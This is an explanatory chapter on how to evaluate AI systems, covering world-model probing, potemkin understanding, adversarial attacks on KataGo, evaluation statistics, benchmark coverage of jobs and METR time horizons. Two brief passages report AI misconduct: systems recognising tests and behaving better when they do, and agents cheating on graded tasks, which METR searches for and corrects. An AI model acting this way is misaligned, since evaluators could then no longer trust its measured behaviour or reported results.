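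In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. The networks never saw a map. One network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, told Brodsky in *How smart is machine intelligence?* that it is hard to imagine a person doing this without understanding the map.

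The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The map stayed the same and a legal route always remained, although people sometimes describe this as closing streets. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
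|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model's training routes averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of rides that long would have no detour at all (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the remaining third. The model trained on aimless routes handled detours much better, and its training data included far more ways of getting from one corner to another.

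Earlier researchers usually checked such models by measuring how often their moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show why that is a poor check. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without using the position, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

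Their own check compares two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones for each. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this check, and the random-wandering model scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-wandering model's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it scored only 0.21 when tested on whether it accepted the same further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open.

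Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the taxi models were very far from recovering the street map now looks wrong for the random-wandering model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's current corner from that model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. For corners they had held back, they could also predict the next corner 89.2% of the time from the model's internal state and a legal turn.

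The model's internal map was good, but the model sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of corners in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true corner weakens, the pattern for another corner can replace it. The tests made this more likely. The trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map typically began 32 moves from the destination, while training rides began nine moves away. The check with two routes was also misleading. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model had placed both routes at the correct shared corner in every pair, including the 94 that failed the check. The errors came later, on long and unusual continuations.

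When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true corner, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Smaller networks reached about 78% even though their maps were no better, apparently because they lost track of their position less often.

The original conclusion is much better supported for the models that gave the most efficient directions. In the shortest-route model, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of corners, and the model never completed the severe detour test. An evaluator who sees only the directions therefore can't tell whether a failed detour means that a system has no usable map or that it has one but can't keep track of where it is.

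### Abilities that go together in people

Examiners can test people with a handful of questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and a keystone as a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that gets them all right must be the correct one.

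The definition refers only to human interpretations. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could use concepts they could define. The models first defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

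The models got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. In the recognition tasks, they misjudged about 28% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the problem look bigger. This is a fair objection for recognition, but the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Its stronger point is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so people may show some of the same gap between defining a concept and using it. The writer still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That is probably right for rhymes, but it is less clear for the examples of psychological bias, which came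 from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a fresh conversation which it was. This test doesn't require outside labels. Without the paper's doubling of the scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 1.5%. A model can be consistent and still wrong, but o3-mini's result shows that even in 2025, not all language models often contradicted themselves.

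Whole benchmarks have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines which of 56 benchmarks have scores that rise and fall together. Whether an AI judge did the scoring was a better predictor of which benchmarks gave similar results than the ability they were supposed to measure. This difference was about twice as large among newer models. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in models, so an evaluator who expects them to needs evidence from models.

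### Looking inside

Beckmann and colleagues relied on methods that researchers had developed on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to continue games with legal moves. It might have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

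The researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the network at many points in many games, then trained a small separate program, called a probe, to work out from that activity what was on each square. If a probe succeeds on games it was not trained on, the layer's activity contains information about the board.

A probe can fail because the evaluator has looked for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues got poor results from linear probes, the simplest kind, and needed a more complicated one. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

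A probe can also succeed when the model makes no use of the information. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity so that the probe's output for one square changed. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the internal board helps cause the moves. In the taxi study, Beckmann and colleagues similarly edited the model's position to a corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn that was correct from the new corner. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random corner. The random-corner comparison addresses the objection that any disturbance might have changed the turn.

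Finding a map inside a system doesn't show that the system can rely on it. Li and colleagues trained one Othello model on championship games and another on artificial ones, and both did well on the usual checks. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, the model trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship model failed at once.

These methods require access to the network's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders. They are also easiest to use when the evaluator knows exactly what the system should represent, such as the 64 squares of an Othello board or the streets of Manhattan. Nobody has a comparable list for a customer's complaint or a patient's history.

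### Opponents that search for a weakness

In all these experiments a person chose what to change, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues left that choice to a program. They trained the program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to escape. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same strategy to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

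KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations of the ring.

KataGo had learned to avoid particular traps but not to recognize when a ring of stones was in danger of capture. Testing a few hand-picked variations would probably not have revealed this, because the defended program passed the obvious ones.

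### Objections to these tests

One failure doesn't show that an ability is missing. KataGo still beats everyone who plays in the usual way, and the distinction between performance and competence applies to altered tests as much as to ordinary ones. The ring disproves only a claim without exceptions, such as "KataGo always recognises when its stones are in danger". To judge most practical claims, an evaluator needs to know how often the system fails and whether the cases it fails on will come up in use.

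People fail altered tests too, which is a reason to test some people alongside the models. The comparison might show that readers of Reddit posts disagree about bias as often as the models did or, as with the ring in Go, that ordinary players see a danger the machine misses.

Altered items may also just be harder, as *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) points out about new benchmarks. One of Ananya's examples has the same problem. Researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary arithmetic and then in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. It did much better on the ordinary version. But that sum requires no carrying in ordinary arithmetic and two carries in base 9, where 7 + 2 is written "10" and the answer is 100. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary sum with two carries, such as 38 + 62. If GPT-4 got that right and still failed in base 9, carrying could not explain the failure.

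A pass on an altered test may be no more trustworthy than a pass on the original, because developers can train on known alterations too, as KataGo's developers did with the ring. The pass then shows only that the model can handle that alteration. Evaluators therefore need unpublished types of change as well as new items of the same type.

Findings of failure also go out of date. Ananya reports that GPT-4 and its predecessors rarely multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly. A current model can do this by running one line of code, although a test that allows code doesn't measure whether the model can carry out the steps itself. Models also handle unfamiliar rules much better than they did, at least in games, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the definition tests of Mancoridis and colleagues on this year's models, so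 their error rates describe the models of 2024 and early 2025 and may be far too high for today's.

### Designing a variation test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the delivery system from the previous section plans its routes or replays familiar ones. As in a test of rival goals, the evaluator first writes down what each explanation predicts for each change, this time in numbers. With a bridge closed, a planner might win at least 85% of rounds and a replayer fewer than 40%. A result of 60% would then be inconclusive, and nobody could later call it a success. The evaluator should also check that each change makes the old answer wrong, which the order to output J did not do.

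Some changes should alter the right answer, such as closing a bridge on the best route, and others should not, such as renaming the streets or closing a bridge that no sensible route would use. Using both kinds exposes systems that ignore changes as well as systems that react to every change. The evaluator can also withhold something essential, such as the addresses, to see whether the system succeeds when it shouldn't be able to. Each change that makes the task harder needs a control that is equally hard but familiar. If the closed bridge adds ten minutes to a round, the control is an ordinary round with ten minutes less to spare.

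The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the drop that matters. If the system wins 90% of ordinary rounds and 80% of altered ones, with n rounds of each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n), or 0.5/√n. With 100 rounds of each, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, as large as the drop itself. With 400 of each, it is about five. Spreading the 400 altered rounds over 20 different changes is better than closing the same bridge every time. Running each round in both ordinary and altered form also helps, because differences between rounds then largely cancel out.

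Human couriers should play the same rounds with the same information and a comparable chance to practise, so that researchers can compare the drop in their success rate with the drop in the system's. If the system drops from 95% to 70% and the couriers drop from 95% to 85%, difficulty might account for 10 of the system's 25 lost percentage points, and the other 15 need another explanation.

Finally, the evaluator should keep some changes secret for testing later models and report every change tried, including those that made no difference. An evaluator who tries 50 changes and publishes only the one that broke the system has found a real weakness, but readers can't tell how rare it is. If the system's developer publishes only the other 49, readers won't know the weakness exists.

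## Estimating performance on tasks that were not tested

A delivery system that copes with closed bridges and renamed streets probably isn't just replaying familiar routes, but its buyer will also want to know how often it will succeed on untested rounds. An evaluator can estimate that rate best for tasks of exactly the same kind as the tested ones.

### More tasks of the same kind

Suppose a company tests a system that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in its accounts. The company draws 50 invoices at random from last year's files, and the system enters 47 correctly, or 94%. Over many more such invoices, the success rate could be higher or lower. A confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result.

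The exact method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, sets each end of the interval at a true rate that would make the observed result unlikely. If the true rate were about 83%, the system would get 47 or more right out of 50 only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 99%, the system would get 47 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 83% to 99%.

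The simpler formula from the warehouse example, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, works well enough for 500 runs, but for 47 invoices out of 50 it gives an interval of 87% to 101%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For a system that gets 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true success rate were certain to be 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on synthetic and real test results, and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. For the 47 invoices out of 50, the Wilson interval is 84% to 98%, slightly narrower than the exact interval.

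When a system has not failed at all, the rule of three is an even quicker method. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 50 invoices without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 invoices without an error.

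Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, and evaluators should ask the same about their graders. If the company's checking program catches only half of the wrong entries, finding no errors in n invoices raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n. The rule can also make a system look worse than it is, because 3/n is only the highest plausible rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule may assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than the true one. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the exact interval starts at zero when a test turns up no harmful answers, so the true rate might be far below 3/n.

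All these methods assume that each run is a new draw from the tasks of interest, so repeated runs of the same task don't count as new draws. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, but these covered only four tasks.

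If those had been 20 different tasks drawn at random, Mercor could have been 95% confident of a success rate above 86% on such tasks, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With four tasks, the figure is only 47%, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. The attempts do show that Opus 5 is reliable on those four, and the accountants did the same ones, so the comparison is fair for those tasks. But Barton concludes that frontier models are faster and more accurate than junior accountants on "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks", a category that includes many more than four tasks.

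A formula shows what repetition can and can't do. If an evaluator runs each of T tasks r times, the square of the standard error of the average score is

v/T + (p(1 − p) − v)/(Tr),

where p is the average success rate and v is the variance of the individual tasks' success rates. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a system always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two. Then v equals p(1 − p), the second term is zero, and the standard error is 12.6 percentage points whether the evaluator runs each task once or a thousand times. Someone who mistook the 10,000 runs for 10,000 tasks would report 0.4 points.

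Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor has extended it with new, unpublished tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original and 62.9% on the extension. For a pass/fail test with 220 items, the size of the public GDPval set, the interval around 85.6% would be about 80% to 90%. Among five leading models, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the original tasks (78.6%) and the highest on the new ones (65.3%). Harder tasks or contamination could explain the drop, as with ExploitBench. Either way, the two sets don't behave like random samples from the same collection of tasks, as they would need to for the interval to apply to both.

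### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability, but evaluators can summarise them in two very different ways. If a system has probability p of succeeding at a task on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, usually called pass@k, and every time with probability pᵏ, usually called pass^k. τ-Bench used pass^k, the stricter measure, on its airline tasks.

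The two measures can distinguish between systems that have the same ordinary score, such as one that has an 80% chance of passing each task and one that always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the rest.

| System | One try | At least once in five | Five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always passes 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

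Retrying a failed task often works with the first system but never with the second. However, the second is easier to work with once users learn which tasks it can do.

An evaluator can estimate pass@k from n tries with c successes as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of all groups of k tries that contain no success. With three successes in ten tries, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

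Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result. A system that finds a valid proof on 5% of its tries will find at least one in 100 tries 99.4% of the time, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify it. Without a checker, the user has 100 supposed proofs, of which about 95 are wrong. Pass^k matters when a system has to handle the same request repeatedly, such as customers asking for a refund that company policy forbids. If a company uses a system to enter each invoice once and nobody checks the entry, the plain success rate is the right measure.

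### When the mix of cases changes

The 50 invoices came from last year's files, but next year's may be different. Performance in use is the average of the system's success rates on each type of case, weighted by how common each type is in use. A test score weights them by how common each type is in the test, so it can be misleading even if every success rate is right.

Suppose the company runs a larger test and sorts the invoices into clean ones, which are typed and complete, and messy ones, which have handwritten corrections or missing order numbers. It then checks what its suppliers send and finds that some invoices are in languages the test left out.

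| Type of invoice | Success rate | Share of the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| Messy | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Never tested | unknown | 0% | 10% |

The test score is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 92.4%. In use, the system is as accurate on each tested type of invoice as it was in the test, so the two tested types contribute 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 68.4%. The untested invoices add between zero and ten percentage points, depending on how many the system gets right, so the overall rate is between 68.4% and 78.4%.

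The range is wider if the rates are uncertain. If the 60% came from only ten messy invoices, six of which the system entered correctly, the exact interval is 26% to 88%, and the overall range becomes roughly 52% to 92%. The company has mostly tested clean invoices, about which it already knew a good deal. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of tests, it should test each type in proportion to w√(s(1 − s)), where w is the type's share in use and s is its success rate. This gives about three messy invoices for every clean one, and the company should reserve some tests for the foreign ones.

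A different mix of invoices can also change which system does better. A second system that gets 90% of clean invoices and 80% of messy ones right would score 89% on the test, lower than the first system. In use, it would get at least 76% of invoices right. The first system could match the second system's overall success rate in use only if its success rate on the untested invoices were 76 percentage points higher than the second system's.

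Tests can also be harder than real use. Benchmark designers often leave out items that current models find easy, because such items don't help distinguish between models. If a test had 10% clean invoices and 90% messy ones, the first system would score 63.6%. It would get 92.4% right at a company whose invoices were mostly clean, in the same proportions as the original test.

The calculation depends on choosing types that capture what makes a case hard. If the messy invoices in use are messier than those in the test, the 60% no longer applies. The share of each type can also change once people start using the system. Staff who learn that it handles clean invoices well may enter the messy ones themselves, which would raise its success rate even though the system has not improved.

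### Long chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that a system can do well one at a time. Closing a company's monthly accounts might take 20 steps. If the system gets each step right 97% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, it will finish the job correctly about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the system corrects half of its errors before they do damage, each step comes out right 98.5% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 74% of the time. If it corrects four out of five, the chain succeeds 89% of the time. Two systems that both score 97% on single steps can therefore have very different success rates on the full job, and testing single steps does not show which one corrects more of its errors.

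Multiplying the rates also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose half of the months are simple and the system makes no mistakes in them, while in the other half it gets 94% of steps right. Its average is still 97%, but it completes 64% of months correctly because the errors are concentrated in fewer months.

The true figure can also be lower than 54%. A long job requires things that no single step does, such as remembering at step 18 what the system decided at step 2, or noticing that the original plan no longer works. Fixing one mistake can break something that was working, and some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, are hard to undo.

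An evaluator can measure recovery by putting a wrong figure into the records at step 5 and seeing whether the system finds it. Testing the system on whole jobs is even better. METR does this to estimate a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### Whether many scores reveal one ability

Invoices and month-end accounts are both accounting work. To predict success at something quite different, people often combine scores from many benchmarks and look for a general ability behind them. Psychologists have done the same with human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman argued that a general factor explained why people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

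The usual method is factor analysis. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. Common variance is the variation that benchmarks share. A factor's proportion of it is the sum of that factor's squared loadings divided by the total for all factors.

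In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or tasks that require tools, and Zhu calls these economic. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had a score on all twelve benchmarks.

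In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. This could reflect a general ability, but it could also arise because newer models are better at almost everything, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together with age. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that followed release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 specified in the analysis plan, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are too imprecise to determine how much of the factor is due to release date. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models may well share an ability that older ones lacked.

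Zhu then checked in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks do not. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether they form a separate factor, keeping a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of random tables of the same size. In the original scores, the first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.8. The second accounted for as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, below its threshold of 1.6. After the date adjustment, again only one factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks are not distinct.

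The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where a benchmark's variance is 1. In this test, a single average therefore left out some information that helps predict scores.

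The two tests disagree partly because, with only 96 rows, a second factor has to be large to stand out from random data, while a small improvement in prediction can still be statistically clear. The improvement appeared with linear regression but reversed with methods based on decision trees, although these predicted less accurately overall. Using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks about as much, so whatever the average misses is not specific to economic tasks.

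For someone choosing a model, the 77% is probably the more useful result. It means that a model's average on other benchmarks is a good guide to its rank on a similar new one. But the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, or about seven points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The eleven predictors also included the other economic benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well purely academic tests would predict economic ones. Zhu adds that a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their release dates, and recommends comparing models from the same period.

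Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern in an older and much larger collection of 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the agreement between them.

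Kearns proposed a model that accounts for size, and it split the dominant factor into several, the two largest with 41% and 36% of the common variance. He concluded that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. This is doubtful, because his model also transformed the scores in a way that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. When he applied this transformation without including size, the split was nearly the same, at 41% and 37%. Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on the belief that the correction for size caused the change, and later acknowledged the mistake. In Zhu's data, a transformation of the same type increased the dominant factor's share to 91.8%. The share evidently depends a good deal on how the researcher sets up the analysis, so a figure like 72% is weak evidence that models have one general ability.

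Kearns's model also had a lower average error than an established method when predicting performance on hidden puzzle sets (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error of 3.56.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take the opposite approach and assume a single ability from the start. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

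score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. On their scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o 1.77. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts about 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o.

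This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, and the scale fits well for such a simple formula. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. The formula also can't predict scores on a new kind of task until some models have tried it, because the task's difficulty is unknown until then.

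### Matching abilities to demands

When a single score is not enough to predict performance on a task, an evaluator can measure several abilities and compare them with what the task requires. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help in predicting the next jump if we don't know how high the bar was on earlier attempts. We can predict that the athlete will fail at three metres once we know that two metres is the most they can clear.

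Prunty and colleagues chose 18 abilities, including various kinds of memory, control of attention, spatial understanding and social communication. For each, they wrote a rubric with levels from 0, where an item doesn't need the ability, to 5, which only a small minority of people could manage. A language model used the rubrics to rate existing benchmark items. The researchers then estimated the level at which each of an AI system's abilities fails, based on which items it passed and failed. They defend using a language model to judge items meant for language models, which may seem circular, on the grounds that it only applies rubrics that experts wrote and that such ratings are known to agree well with those of human experts.

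To describe the work, they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their activities. Workers can judge this better than they can guess what an AI system can do, and their answers don't go out of date with every new model. With such a profile, the company could make a reasoned guess about performance on the foreign invoices it never tested.

The method has a weakness that the high jumper example doesn't, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not what level the work required. Suppose planning has a weight of 0.7 in some job and conversation 0.3, and a system is at level 5 in planning and level 1 in conversation. Its weighted average is 3.8 out of 5, which looks good, but the system will fail if the job needs level 3 in conversation. The researchers acknowledge that their scores don't test for such thresholds, and they recommend using the method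 to choose what to try out at work, then running a pilot. They also checked that the method could recover the known abilities of simulated agents, which is easier than predicting success in a real job.

Profiles are useful even when they don't raise the success rate, because they make failures easier to predict. If a system gets 85% of invoices right and the other 15% are the handwritten ones, the company can give those to a person and trust the rest. A system that gets 94% right but fails at random may create more work, since someone has to check every invoice.

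### Work that no benchmark covers

All of these methods start from existing tests, and most jobs have none. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark item to the tasks it represented, and a task counted as covered if at least five items matched it. Only 924 tasks (4.9%) met that standard, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

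Even within legal work, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three groups to a similar degree.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this finding because it could sell the missing benchmarks. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a post by the company's chief executive announcing $750 million of new investment, describes a business that sells data and evaluations to AI laboratories and other large companies. Mercor does state the map's main faults. The map's 29 benchmarks are an incomplete selection, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor limited the number from each field and left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, so AI may already do some of the apparently untested work well.

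Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger collection of 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, reported in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples they mapped and legal work 0.3%, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. The researchers suspect that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens using benchmarks to predict job automation to searching under a streetlight.

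The untested invoices in the earlier example were a tenth of the total and left a range of ten percentage points. If 90% of working hours in the economy go to tasks with little or no coverage, then by the same calculation, even a system that succeeded at every covered task could be capable of anywhere from 10% to 100% of the work, measured in hours. The range could be narrower if abilities carry over from tested to untested work, but Zhu only used results on some benchmarks to predict results on others from the same leaderboard. To estimate performance on a court clerk's job, someone would first have to collect a sample of what court clerks do.

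## Comparing test results with real work

Some organisations have collected samples of real work and recorded how well AI systems do it. The results often look much worse than the test scores, and researchers disagree about how much of the gap is real.

An evaluator can start by listing how the test differs from the setting of use. For the invoice system from the previous section, the list might look like this:

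- The instructions are vaguer. In the test, the system gets an invoice and a fixed set of rules. At work, a manager writes "can you sort out the Hansen account", and the system first has to find out what is wrong with it.
- Feedback comes late or never. The test program checks each entry within a second, but an auditor may take eight months to find a wrong one.
- Other people are acting at the same time. A supplier sends a corrected invoice while a colleague edits the same record.
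- Mistakes last. Nobody can reset the bank after the system pays the wrong supplier.
- Some quality standards are unwritten. Every field in an entry can be right and the accountant may still reject it, because she wanted four small purchases grouped under one project.
- The system may recognise a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems typically do, and behave better as a result.

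Most of these differences make real work harder, but some make it easier. The system can ask the manager what she meant, and the accountant will probably accept a wrongly formatted date that a strict grading program would reject. The evaluator needs results from real work to find out how much each difference matters.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the test result that people most often compare with real work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts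 as a two-hour task.

Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. Programs and people search the records for cheating, and METR corrects the scores where they find it. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, H is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the fraction is one half. Suppose H is two hours and b is 0.86. The agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to take about 34 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

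The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

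METR times professionals who get the same instructions as the agent and have never seen the project before. They probably take longer than someone who does such work every day, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

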